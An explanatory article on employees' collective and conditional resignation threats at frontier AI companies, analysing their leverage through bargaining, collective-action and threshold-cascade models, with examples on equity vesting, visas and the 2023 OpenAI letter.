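# Collective and conditional resignation threats as leverage over AI company decisions

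## What a collective or conditional threat to resign is

A collective resignation threat is a joint statement by many employees that they will, or may, leave unless their employer meets a demand. In a conditional threat, employees say in advance that they will leave if the company ever takes some named step. In both cases, people with no formal say over a decision try to change it by threatening to deprive the company of their work. The subject has drawn interest at companies that build advanced AI because some of their staff think the technology could end in catastrophe, and because these companies depend heavily on a fairly small number of skilled people.

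Suppose two engineers at an AI company, Ruth and Daniel, both think it is about to release a model without testing it properly. Ruth resigns on Monday. She gives up the company shares she has not yet earned, and by evening she has lost access to the internal documents that worried her. Her manager gives her projects to someone else. She has no more work to withhold, so she has no leverage left. Daniel stays, and is one of 600 of the company's 800 engineers who sign a letter telling the chief executive that they will quit on Friday unless she postpones the release. By Monday evening he has lost almost nothing, and the chief executive has four days to decide whether to postpone or risk losing three quarters of her engineers. If she postpones, everyone goes back to work and nobody has lost a job. If she refuses, Daniel has to decide whether to quit.

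The obvious difference between them is the number of people involved, but the order of events matters as well. Ruth resigned without asking for anything, while Daniel made a demand first and will resign only if the company refuses. Large numbers and a prior demand don't always go together. A single researcher whom the company badly needs may threaten to leave and get her way, while 600 engineers may leave over two years for the same reason without ever making a demand, and managers can replace them one at a time.

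### Petitions, resignations, threats, pledges and strikes

Employees who object to a decision have roughly five things they can do about it, and news coverage tends to blur them.

In a collective resignation threat, many employees make a demand together and say they will leave if it is refused. This differs from a petition, which names no consequence for refusal, and from an individual resignation, in which one person leaves, with or without a public explanation. In the best-known case in the AI industry, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter in November 2023 saying they might leave unless the board resigned and brought back the chief executive it had just dismissed.

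A conditional pledge is a promise to quit or stop work that binds only if a stated condition is met. The condition is usually a red line, meaning a company action that the pledge names as the reason to leave. It may also include a quorum, a minimum number of signers without which the pledge binds nobody. A collective threat is also conditional ("unless you postpone"), but a threat like Daniel's letter responds to a decision that managers have already made or are about to make. A pledge is made before any such decision, perhaps years before, and the company may never approach the red line. One person can also make a pledge alone.

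In a strike, employees stop working but keep their jobs and intend to return. In a research strike, they stop working only on chosen products or projects. For example, a team might refuse to work on a military contract but keep repairing the company's chatbot.

| Act | What each person gives up | Can the person undo it? | Bargaining power afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petition | Some goodwill, and privacy if the names are public | The name stays on record, but the job goes on | About what it was before |
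| Individual resignation | Salary, unearned shares, access, influence inside | Only if the employer agrees | Almost none inside the company; a public voice outside it |
| Collective resignation threat | Goodwill at signing; everything a resigner loses if it comes to that | Yes, until people actually leave | High until the deadline, gone after a walkout, weaker after a climbdown |
| Conditional pledge | The freedom to stay on quietly if the company crosses the red line | Yes, at a cost in reputation | Lasts as long as the company stays behind the line and believes the pledge |
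| Strike or research strike | Pay, in a full strike; in both, some risk to the job or career | Yes, by going back to work | Lasts through the strike, and staff can strike again |

A person who has resigned can still influence the company by informing journalists, regulators or legislators, who may then put pressure on it. They may take the person more seriously for having given up a job. This influence tends to fade, since a former employee's knowledge of a fast-moving company goes out of date within months.

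The threat has the opposite weakness. Signing is easy, so managers can reasonably wonder how many of the signers would resign. Nobody doubts Ruth's sincerity, but managers won't know until Friday whether Daniel is sincere. If he and most of the others still work there the following Monday, managers will take the next letter less seriously.

Pledges are hard to word. If the pledge is "We will leave if the company releases a dangerous model," every signer can later conclude that the model being released is not dangerous. "We will leave if the company releases a model without publishing the results of an outside test" is much easier to check, but it may not cover the danger the signers had in mind. Managers must also know about a pledge for it to influence them, however firmly the signers mean it. When a pledge works, the company avoids the action that would trigger it and nobody quits, so an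 outsider cannot easily tell whether the pledge had any effect.

A petition is also harder to distinguish from a threat in practice than in principle. Signers might write that they "could not in good conscience continue" under some policy without giving a date or saying what they would do, but a manager would be unwise to treat their letter as a mere request. The useful test is whether the signers have committed to doing anything if the company refuses.

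### The companies and the people who work there

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic in the lead that June, ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI. It warned that the lead might not last, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. Google does most of its frontier work at Google DeepMind. Meta and several Chinese companies also train large models.

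OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much larger since the 2023 letter. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reports that OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300 around that time. OpenAI now has around 4,500, and Anthropic had about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Google DeepMind employs several thousand people inside a far larger parent company. At OpenAI, 700 signatures would have covered about nine in ten staff then, but would cover fewer than one in six now. At least four in five of OpenAI's current staff joined after the letter and so took no part in it.

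The number of people threatening to resign is a poor guide to their leverage. A frontier lab can replace salespeople, recruiters, lawyers and accountants from a large labour market. It is much harder to replace the researchers who have run the biggest training runs, or the engineers who keep tens of thousands of chips working on one job without a failure ruining it. Much of what they know is unpublished, and some of it has never been written down. Losing a few dozen of these people could stall a new model, while losing several hundred other staff might mostly delay routine work such as invoicing. Safety researchers also have rare skills, but a company can often ship a product without them, at least for a while.

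Employees who are hard to replace now may not stay that way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If that succeeds, the labs will need fewer of the people whose departure would hurt them today.

### Shares, cash and visas

Frontier labs pay a large part of their compensation in equity, or ownership of the company. This is usually stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares once certain conditions are met. The main condition is staying at the company for a set time, and earning equity this way is called vesting. On a common four-year schedule at American technology companies, a quarter of the grant vests at the end of the first year and the rest vests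 in monthly or quarterly portions. An engineer who receives 48,000 units on that schedule and leaves after 18 months keeps 18,000 and forfeits 30,000. At $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic first sold stock to the public on 19 November 2026, the forfeited units are worth about $2.5 million.

Reporting on that sale, Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, put the average employee's stake above $40 million and counted at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) shows the arithmetic behind the average. It values about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units at $83 each and divides the total by 5,300 employees, which gives $43.9 million per employee before taxes and the cost of exercising the options. The median stake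 is probably much nearer to $10 million than to $44 million, since estimates that Cameron cites put up to 2,800 employees, roughly half the workforce, above $10 million.

The amount an employee would lose by resigning is more relevant to a threat to resign than the amount she owns. It is also smaller, because people who resign normally keep their vested equity. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's restricted stock units had not yet met their service condition on the day of the listing. At $83 a share, those units are worth about $85 billion, or about $16 million per employee on average. Some of the options are presumably unvested too, so the average loss would be higher.

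Employees can't easily turn vested shares in a private company into cash, because the shares have no open market. They mostly wait for a tender offer, a sale arranged by the company in which staff can sell some of their shares at a set price. Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, describes one that Anthropic launched in February 2026, sized at $5 billion to $6 billion and valuing the company at about $350 billion. Both current and former employees could sell. The company chooses who may take part, so a lab that excluded former employees would give its staff a reason to stay until the next sale. OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027, so its employees still depend on tender offers. Even a listing does not let all employees sell at once. Anthropic's filing sets staged dates on which restricted shares become eligible for resale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic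 Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

Equity can also carry votes, but Anthropic's employees cannot use theirs to outvote the founders, so their leverage against the founders is their labour. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, so they would win even if employees pooled every ordinary share they own. A separate body of financially disinterested trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters and has no economic value. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust, but this helps employees only when they agree with the founders.

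Immigration status can make resigning harder, regardless of the shares an employee holds. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, and the usual visa for skilled workers there, the H-1B, covers work for the employer that applied for it. When the job ends, for whatever reason, the holder generally has up to 60 days to find another employer that will file a new application, switch to another status, or leave the country. A spouse and children on dependent visas face the same deadline. The employer often sponsors the worker's application for permanent residence as well, and a worker who leaves at an early stage may have to begin it again. Immigration status is affected only when a worker carries out the threat, not when they sign it, so two colleagues who sign the same letter may be offering to give up very different things. The evidence on how much pay and visas keep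 people from leaving is patchy.

When do such threats work, given that managers can often wait, hire replacements or call a bluff? Why have employees of frontier labs so seldom made one over safety, when OpenAI's staff took only three days to make one over the dismissal of a chief executive? And should a few thousand highly paid people have an employee veto, the practical power to block a company's decision by withholding their labour, when that decision may affect everyone else?

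## Why a group's threat can move a company when one person's cannot

When Ruth resigned, her manager gave her projects to a colleague. That worked because the colleague knew roughly what Ruth knew and could find the time. If 60 people leave the same part of a company in one week, the people who would have covered for them or trained their replacements are gone too. Sixty departures at once can therefore do far more than 60 times the damage of one.

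Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, studied pay bargaining on the assumption that employment contracts are not binding. In an earlier version of their work, *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (1993), an employee can quit or renegotiate her pay at any time before production starts, and the firm can't replace her by then because training a newcomer takes too long. If she leaves, the firm loses her output and has to bargain again with everyone who stayed.

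In a simple example, a firm has two employees, neither of whom has another job to go to. One of them alone would produce 4 units of revenue, and both together produce 6. Every negotiation splits the gain from agreement evenly, so a lone employee and the firm would each get 2. When two employees bargain separately, each gets 4/3 and the firm keeps 10/3. This is an even split because an employee who left would lose 4/3, and the firm's profit would fall by the same amount, from 10/3 to 2. If the two form a union, the firm must settle with both or produce nothing, so the union and the firm each get 3. The employees' combined pay is then 1/3 of a unit higher than when they bargained separately.

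Now suppose that one employee alone would produce only 2, while both together still produce 6. Bargaining separately, the employees get 10/3 between them, and a union would cut that to 3. Each is already close to indispensable, because the firm loses 4 of its 6 units if either one leaves, and by uniting they give up the chance to use that threat separately. So joint bargaining over pay helps staff when the second departure would hurt the firm more than the first, and harms them when the reverse is true.

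A frontier lab probably has teams of both kinds. But a dispute over releasing a model differs from a dispute over pay, because the company can't divide a postponement among its engineers. Suppose the release in the second example is worth 5 units to the firm. The firm would lose 4 units if one employee left and 6 if both did, so they can stop the release only by threatening to leave together. Even people who would do better negotiating their salaries separately may need each other to change a decision.

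Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, showed that the step-by-step negotiation in the 1996 paper doesn't produce the equal shares behind the wage figures, because employees who bargain early get more than those who bargain late. The equal shares are still the stable outcome, meaning that neither side has reason to reopen it, and Brügemann and colleagues devised a slightly different order of negotiation that does produce them.

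### What managers compare

Managers who face a joint threat can give in, at a cost of D, which is whatever the disputed decision is worth to the company. Or they can refuse and risk L(k), the loss if k people leave. If p is the chance that those people carry out the threat, managers who care only about the company's expected losses should give in when

p × L(k) > D

The economist Thomas Schelling derived the same condition in different notation in *Randomization of Promises and Threats* (1980). He gave the threatened side a payoff of 0 if it complies, 1 if it defies an empty threat, and −X if it defies a real one. It should comply when the chance of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X). The numerator, 1, corresponds to D, the gain from defying successfully instead of complying. The denominator, 1 + X, corresponds to L, the loss when punishment moves the defier's payoff from 1 to −X.

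Suppose that losing one engineer costs a company $2 million, losing 60 together costs $1.2 billion, and releasing a model on time is worth $500 million. One engineer's threat to leave will not stop the release, even if managers are certain it will be carried out. If managers think there is a 50% chance that the 60 will leave, the expected loss is $600 million and they should postpone. At 30%, the expected loss is $360 million and they should release. The break-even point is about 42%. If the losses merely added up, 60 departures would cost $120 million, which is less than the release is worth, and the threat would fail even if everyone believed it.

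In practice, managers will often expect some signers to leave and others to stay, which weakens the threat. Suppose the cost rises as a fixed power of the number of leavers, chosen to fit the two figures above. Then 30 departures cost about $406 million, less than half the cost of 60. Managers who are sure that exactly half the signers will leave should release the model, but managers who see an even chance that all 60 or none will leave should postpone, even though both expect 30 departures on average. Signers therefore have more leverage if they will all do the same thing than if each will decide alone.

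D can exceed the profit at stake, because managers may worry about the next demand. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that a party with many similar negotiations ahead can plausibly claim that giving way in this one would weaken it in the others. L can shrink if the company has a good outside option, meaning the best alternative it has if the relationship ends. A rival's recently dismissed team might be one. Advance warning can also reduce L by giving managers time to train deputies and get undocumented methods written down.

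According to Schelling, the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act it is meant to prevent before anyone can make the threat. Employees can't make a company postpone a release that has already happened. A company can also release a model in steps, each too small to provoke a walkout, perhaps by giving it to a few business customers in March and a few thousand in April.

### Why managers doubt the threat

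Suppose the chief executive refuses and releases the model on Friday. Daniel threatened to resign in order to prevent the release. Resigning now would not undo it, and he would lose his unvested shares. If he considers only his own interests, he should stay, and his managers can work this out too. Schelling observed that people who make this kind of threat would never gain by carrying it out, but they can gain by committing themselves in advance to doing so, because if the threat works they never have to act on it.

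The problem disappears for someone who would want to leave anyway. An engineer who threatens to resign with a standing offer from a rival lab at similar pay is telling her managers what she will do. Good outside options therefore raise p, even if nobody takes them. Unvested equity lowers p. It averaged about $16 million per person at Anthropic's listing, and few competitors would replace that much for hundreds of people at once.

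Employees without such offers can make backing down worse for themselves. Schelling gives the example of a house buyer who would pay $20,000 if he had to. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would then cost him $24,000 in all, so the seller can believe his refusal to go above $16,000. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet.

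Most people stake their reputations instead. In another of Schelling's examples, union leaders who want $2 an hour persuade the members that any competent negotiator could get it, so management can see that the leaders would lose their posts by accepting $1.60. This works only if outsiders can observe both the demand and the outcome. A signed public letter makes both visible, since everyone can see afterwards who is still at work. Dutta (2024) has since built a formal model of the idea, in which negotiators can commit to a demand because concessions are harmful to the side that makes them. In that model, the two sides either agree at once or start from incompatible demands and concede only after a delay.

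Vague wording makes a group's threat much less credible, because managers can foresee that the signers may not follow through. Signers who promised to leave over a "dangerous" model can talk themselves out of leaving, and managers will encourage them to, since neither side wants a walkout when the time comes. Schelling therefore advised tying threats to visible acts, even arbitrary ones, and leaving as little as possible to discretion.

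A deadline takes away the company's easiest response, which is to wait, and leaves managers less time to prepare for the departures. But it matters who can still act when time runs out. Schelling borrowed the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law, where it refers to the party who could still have prevented a collision after the other no longer could. If Daniel and his colleagues have submitted resignations that take effect on Friday unless the chief executive postpones, she has the last clear chance. If they plan to meet on Friday to decide what to do, they keep that chance, and she may well wait for their decision.

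Binding oneself this firmly is dangerous, because the chief executive may already have promised investors the release date, and then the two sides can't both keep their commitments. Schelling's treatment of chance suggests a less drastic threat. A threat hurts its maker only if it fails, but any threat may fail through a misunderstanding, so the best threat has a probability of being carried out that is just large enough to work. In the $500 million example that means a little over 42%, so a letter stating that employees "may" resign can be strong enough. The uncertainty has to be real, though, because managers will discount a "may" if they think the signers are free to choose and would rather stay. They have more to fear from a walkout that the organisers could no longer call off because dozens of angry people are making up their own minds.

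Making a company reverse a decision is harder than keeping it from making one. Schelling observed that when a threat is meant to force a reversal, the harm often has to start at once and continue until the other side gives way. Employees could attempt this by resigning in batches, for example ten a week until the company withdraws the model. But the method suits a strike much better, because people who resign use up their leverage as they go, and the company can cover for the first ten more easily than for any later group.

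### Why people who agree may still not sign

When a threat needs 60 signers, each potential signer has a reason to leave it to the others. If the company postpones the release, everyone who wanted a postponement gets it, whether or not they signed. The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that self-interested members of a large group will therefore not act for their common interest, even if they all agree on what it is and how to achieve it. Ostrom recounts that this argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson allowed exceptions for small groups, for coercion, and for separate rewards that go only to those who contribute. He concluded that unions can seldom survive without some form of compulsory membership.

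Employees who fear an AI catastrophe are not thinking only of themselves, and Olson regarded altruism as a possible exception, though one of little practical importance. But altruism doesn't remove the whole difficulty, as the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) showed in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* with the example of a town that needs a dike. A resident who helps build it gets a payoff of 900 if the others help and −100 if they don't, because a half-built dike holds back nothing. A resident who stays home gets 950 if the others build the dike and 0 if they don't. Even if every resident would be ashamed to take the 950, each may still stay home to avoid wasting the effort, because nobody knows that the others feel the same. This lack of assurance about one another is a separate problem from free-riding.

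Under an assurance contract, each person has to contribute only if enough others do. In Tabarrok's town, the mayor announces that work on the dike will start only if enough people turn up to finish it. Nobody then risks the −100 from working on a dike that is never finished, but selfish residents still prefer the 950 from staying at home while others build it to the 900 from helping. If the mayor makes the work conditional on every resident taking part, nobody can get the 950, because the dike won't be built if anyone stays at home.

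Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, studied a version with money. Residents contribute whatever they like towards a streetlight, and a collector buys it if the total is enough and refunds everyone if it is not. In some of the game's equilibria, the light is never bought because no resident can do better by changing only their own choice. Bagnoli and Lipman excluded equilibria that rest on plainly inferior choices or that would collapse if people made occasional mistakes. They proved that in every remaining equilibrium, the residents buy the light whenever it is worth more to them than it costs.

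Bagnoli and Lipman assumed that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. They acknowledged that without this knowledge people may give too little, each hoping that the light will go up anyway. Even a small effort to join causes trouble. Tabarrok noted that if residents have to walk to the town hall to sign up, requiring everyone to take part leaves two equilibria, one in which all sign and one in which none do. Someone who expects the scheme to fail stays at home, which helps make it fail.

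Tabarrok's remedy is to pay the signers if the contract fails. In his dominant assurance contract, an organiser promises each signer a payment F if too few people sign, and collects a price S from each if enough do. The good that the contract funds is worth V to each person, which is more than S. If everyone must sign for the contract to succeed, signing is better whatever the others do. A signer gets F if the contract fails and V − S if it succeeds, while a person who refuses gets nothing, because her refusal makes the contract fail. If fewer signatures are required, some free-riding returns, because exactly the required number sign and the rest benefit without paying. But someone who expects the contract to fail no longer has a reason to hold back, because she expects to collect F.

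Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports that refund bonuses have worked in laboratory tests. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, had good results from paying only early contributors. It is less clear whether an organiser could make money from these bonuses. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a sceptical reply, objects mainly that an organiser can rarely identify many people who all value the good above some minimum. A pledge against an AI company's decision would probably have no revenue, so a donor would have to guarantee the payments.

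A pledge to resign is also less binding than Bagnoli and Lipman's streetlight fund, where the collector already holds the money when the total reaches the target. When a pledge reaches its quorum, the organiser has only promises, and each signer still has to give up a job. A quorum can therefore raise k, the number of people making the threat, without raising p much.

### What one signature is worth

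Suppose an employee is deciding whether to sign a pledge that binds only if a quorum signs. She gains b if the pledge succeeds. If she signs and the quorum is reached, she loses c, which includes the risk that she will have to resign. If the pledge falls short and managers learn that she signed, she loses e, perhaps through a missed promotion. Her decision depends on how many others sign.

| Other signers | Her payoff if she signs | Her payoff if she does not | Gain from signing | Chance |
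| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly one short of the quorum | b − c | 0 | b − c | q |
| At least the quorum | b − c | b | −c | s |
| Two or more short | −e | 0 | −e | f |

Multiplying each gain by its chance and adding them up gives her expected gain from signing:

q(b − c) − s c − f e

Let b be 100 and c be 20. She thinks the pledge will probably fail, so f is 0.8, s is 0.15 and q is 0.05. The first term is then 0.05 × 80, or 4, and the second is 0.15 × 20, or 3. If she would lose 2 from exposure, the third term is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, and she expects to lose 0.6 by signing. If she would lose nothing from exposure, she expects to gain 1. A loss of only 2 is enough to stop her from signing, despite a possible benefit of 100, because she thinks that loss is 80% likely.

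Organisers can bring e close to zero by keeping the names secret until the pledge reaches its quorum. A potential signer can then ignore f, however pessimistic she is about her colleagues. Otherwise, she has to estimate f by guessing how many of them will sign, while each of them makes a similar guess and waits for a personal threshold, the number of others who must act first. The names must be revealed once the quorum is reached, because signers can't stake their reputations on a promise nobody has seen. She must also trust whoever keeps the list. If exposure would mean a loss of 8 and she sees a one in four chance of a leak, her expected loss is 2 again and she will not sign. Paying signers if the pledge fails would help in the same way as secrecy. In this example, any payment above 0.75 would be enough for her to sign despite an exposure loss of 2.

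Secrecy does not reduce the incentive to free-ride, which the term s c represents. Even with e at zero, she should sign only if q(b − c) is greater than s c. If she became more optimistic and raised s from 0.15 to 0.25, with q still at 0.05, she would expect to lose 1 by signing, because she would think the pledge more likely to succeed without her.

The difficulty grows with the size of the group. Suppose a company has 600 engineers, the quorum is 300, and each of the other 599 has a 50% chance of signing. There is about a 3% chance that exactly 299 of them sign, making her signature decisive, and a 50% chance that at least 300 sign without her. Even with perfect secrecy, she expects to lose about 7.4 by signing. Requiring all 600 signatures would rule out free-riding, but then a single refusal would end the pledge. If each of the other 599 were 99% likely to sign, the chance that all of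 them signed would be about 1 in 400, and a loss of just 0.2 from exposure would deter her.

Her reasons for signing may still outweigh all this. In the group of 600, with a quorum of 300 and no exposure, signing becomes worthwhile once b exceeds about 327, or roughly 16 times c. Few people care that much about a change to the holiday policy, but an engineer who believes a release could kill a great many people might easily care that much about stopping it, provided she also believes the threat would work.

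## Thresholds, cascades and hidden opinions in mass resignations

When employees are each waiting for others to sign a pledge, the outcome depends on how many signatures each one is waiting for. The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out where such decisions lead when people can watch one another and join one at a time. A person's threshold is the number or share of the group that must join before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for her, so it reflects her savings and nerve as well as her opinions.

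Suppose a company has 100 engineers whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one engineer at each. The engineer with threshold 0 walks out regardless, the engineer with threshold 1 follows, then the engineer with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have gone. But if the engineer with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, only the first engineer leaves, because none of the other 99 will walk out after a single departure. Granovetter's own example was a potential riot, but he listed strikes among the model's other uses.

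An outsider would probably conclude that the first workforce was furious and the second contented, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the cascade stops at the first point where F(r) = r. The average threshold does not settle where that point is. Granovetter took 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25 and varied only the spread. With a standard deviation just below 12.2, about six people act. Just above it, nearly everyone does.

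Chance in hiring could lead two AI companies that recruit from the same pool to respond to the same provocation in opposite ways. Granovetter imagined drawing random groups of 100 from a large population with equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0% to 99%. About 37% of the groups contain nobody who will act first. Another 14% contain one such person but nobody who will act second. So in just over half the groups, at most one person acts.

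The absence of a mass exit is therefore weak evidence of what a company's staff think. It is not evidence of hidden alarm either, since staff who see nothing wrong would also stay.

### What people hide before and after a cascade

Granovetter took thresholds as given. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) explained where they might come from by distinguishing a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from her public preference, which she lets others see. When social or career pressure makes the two differ, she is engaging in preference falsification. Kuran assumed that her public stance has a negligible effect on the outcome, so she considers only its effect on her reputation and integrity.

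In a company, let x measure how strongly an employee privately opposes a decision, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of colleagues she expects to oppose it openly. In Kuran's model, she speaks out if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the social reward for siding with the critics and f is the reward for siding with management, and each grows with the size of its camp. N is the satisfaction an employee gets from taking a public position close to her real one. If both social rewards rise in proportion to the size of the camp, and she weighs this satisfaction as heavily as those rewards, the condition reduces to x + S > 1. Suppose x is 0.8 for every employee, which is strong opposition. They all stay silent as long as they expect fewer than a fifth of their colleagues to speak. If some event leads them to expect a quarter, they all speak at once, although nobody has changed her mind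 about the decision.

Revolts surprise even the people who join them because each person knows her own discontent but sees only the public calm that everyone else is helping to maintain. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it. That December, his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied this theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, where people had made governments they despised look invincible by hiding their dislike. His 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, developed the theory further.

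Discontent can worsen without starting a revolt. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population privately holds the most extreme position against the government, yet nobody speaks because the reward for joining an opposition with no members is too small. He thought the French and Iranian revolutions began largely when governments relaxed their repression. The equivalent in a company might be an executive inviting open criticism and discovering how much there is.

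After a cascade, the pressure reverses. Once nearly everyone has signed a letter, refusing attracts attention, so people who would rather stay out of it have a reason to hide their reluctance. Granovetter cited interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to steal cars but could not admit this without losing status. Kuran argued that many Iranians who marched against the Shah had done well under him. He thought this helped explain why revolutionary governments turn on their supporters, whose loyalty they have good reason to doubt. In a later interview with Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, he gave the example of Turkey, where a movement came to power by giving voice to religious people who had felt silenced and then made others hide their views.

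A letter signed by 95% of staff does not establish that 95% agree with it. The near-unanimous OpenAI letter of November 2023 raises this problem. Later recollections are a poor check, because people who joined late tend to say they were convinced earlier than they were and to exaggerate the risks they took.

Kuran's cases are mostly dictatorships, which punish dissent much more harshly than AI companies do. An engineer who criticises a release may miss a promotion, but nobody will imprison her. Staff also have little reason to hide a fear of AI catastrophe, since several chief executives have expressed it in public. They are more likely to hide whether they think their own employer's conduct is bad enough to justify leaving, and they can discuss the danger openly without revealing their threshold for resigning.

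### What colleagues know about one another

In Granovetter's model, people react to what others have already done and can't agree on anything beforehand. Talking can restart a stalled cascade. In the workforce where one person walks out and nobody follows, two engineers have a threshold of 2. If they tell each other so, and each believes the other, they can leave together, because each will then see two others gone, the first person to leave and the other engineer. Three people have now left, which is enough for the engineer with a threshold of 3, and soon all 100 are gone.

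In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999), Chwe modelled people who tell one another their thresholds through a social network. He concluded that older models overstate how fragile collective action is, and traced the extreme sensitivity of Granovetter's results to the assumption that communication never runs both ways. Granovetter had found friendship more of an obstacle. When he gave friends' behaviour extra weight, the cascade of 100 people usually shrank to one. But the friends in his model could only watch each other act, whereas those in Chwe's can say what they would be willing to do.

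Employees also need to know what their colleagues know. Suppose four engineers will each sign a letter only if at least three of the four sign. They sit at the corners of a square, and each has discussed the letter only with the two neighbours. Anna knows that she, Ben and Dora are willing, but she can't count on Ben to sign because she doesn't know what Carl, his other neighbour, told him. If Carl refused, Ben would know of only two willing people, himself and Anna, and would not sign. The same is true of Dora. All four engineers are in Anna's position, so none of them can safely sign, even though all are willing and each knows of enough willing people.

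If Anna, Ben and Dora had discussed it together, all three could sign. Their willingness would be common knowledge, meaning that each would know it, know that the others knew it, and so on without end. Chwe proved that cliques, groups in which every member is in contact with every other, create the common knowledge that collective action needs. A team meeting or a shared message channel can do this, but a series of private chats may not, however many people take part.

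Chwe found that strong ties help more when thresholds are low and weak ties help more when they are high. This is likely because close friends tend to have friends in common, so they form tight groups that can act alone, while acquaintances carry information between groups. A safety team of eight who eat lunch together could organise a small refusal quickly. The same team would do better to know a few people in every other department if the threat needed half the company.

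When people can't talk freely, they have to draw conclusions from turnout. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann modelled a revolt that succeeds if at least K of N people take part. Success is worth 1 to everyone, and each person knows only her own cost of joining, which is between 0 and 1. Each joins if her cost is below some cut-off. With three people of whom two must join, the model has one equilibrium in which the cut-off is one half and the revolt succeeds half the time, and another in which nobody joins.

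In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, her 1994 study of the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, Lohmann argued that people used the size and make-up of each crowd to judge how bad the regime was. Committed dissidents revealed little by turning up, because they would have come anyway, while people with no history of protest revealed a lot. At an AI company, the name of a product manager who has never signed anything may therefore persuade more colleagues than those of ten well-known critics. By the same logic, a disappointing turnout can do more harm than no protest, because it suggests that moderates are not much bothered.

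The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp objected that Lohmann's formal model made unrealistic assumptions and was not based on data. He took surveys from 1990 as evidence that East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If employees also overestimate their influence, more of them will sign a resignation threat than if they judged it accurately. But the surveys took place after the regime had fallen, so protesters could easily have remembered being more hopeful than they were at the time.

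### Polls, running counts and lists of names

Organisers can choose how much colleagues learn about one another.

| Method | What colleagues learn | What they still have to guess | Position of someone who does not sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private poll | Nothing, unless the results get out | How many agree and how many would act | Invisible |
| Published poll | How many agree | How many would act, and who | Invisible |
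| Anonymous running count | How many have signed | Who they are, and whether the count is honest | Invisible |
| Public list of names | How many have signed, and who | How many would really leave | Visible to everyone |

Communist Czechoslovakia measured public opinion and circulated the results in a bulletin that, according to a note in *Now out of Never*, told researchers not to show it even to friends. Similarly, when a company surveys its staff and doesn't share the results, managers learn how much discontent there is, but the discontented employees do not.

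Publishing the poll results helps only to a degree. If 70% of staff think a release is reckless, an engineer with a threshold of 50 still doesn't know whether 50 of them would act. An anonymous count of signatures gives more direct evidence of that. It also creates common knowledge if everyone watches the same page and knows that the others do. The risk is that everyone can also see when a cascade has stalled at one signature.

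A list of names provides information that a total does not. Granovetter gave the example of a man with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined. He would stay out if he weighted everyone equally. But he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. By that count, 63 out of 120 have joined, or 52.5%, so he joins too. Names also show whether the people who would be hardest to replace have signed, which matters to both colleagues and managers.

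However, a public list also shows who hasn't signed, which pressures reluctant people to add their names. Organisers get more signatures this way, but the reluctant signers' promises to resign are less credible. An anonymous count doesn't create this pressure, so each signature on it is probably more sincere. Yet Schelling's reason for wanting public commitments still holds. Publishing names binds each signer more firmly because she will be embarrassed if she stays.

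A quorum with secret names avoids part of this trade-off, because nobody has to be first. Suppose the workforce in which the cascade stopped at one is offered a pledge that binds only when 60 people have signed. Anyone with a threshold of 59 or less can sign immediately, since the pledge will bind her only if at least 59 others have signed too. Exactly 60 people have such thresholds, and once they act, the remaining 40 follow one by one.

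### Signing a threat and carrying it out

Everyone in that example does what they promised, but quitting is a much bigger sacrifice than signing and is harder to undo, so most people will have a higher threshold for leaving than for signing. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, an engineer on an H-1B visa will probably have a higher threshold for leaving than a colleague with a green card.

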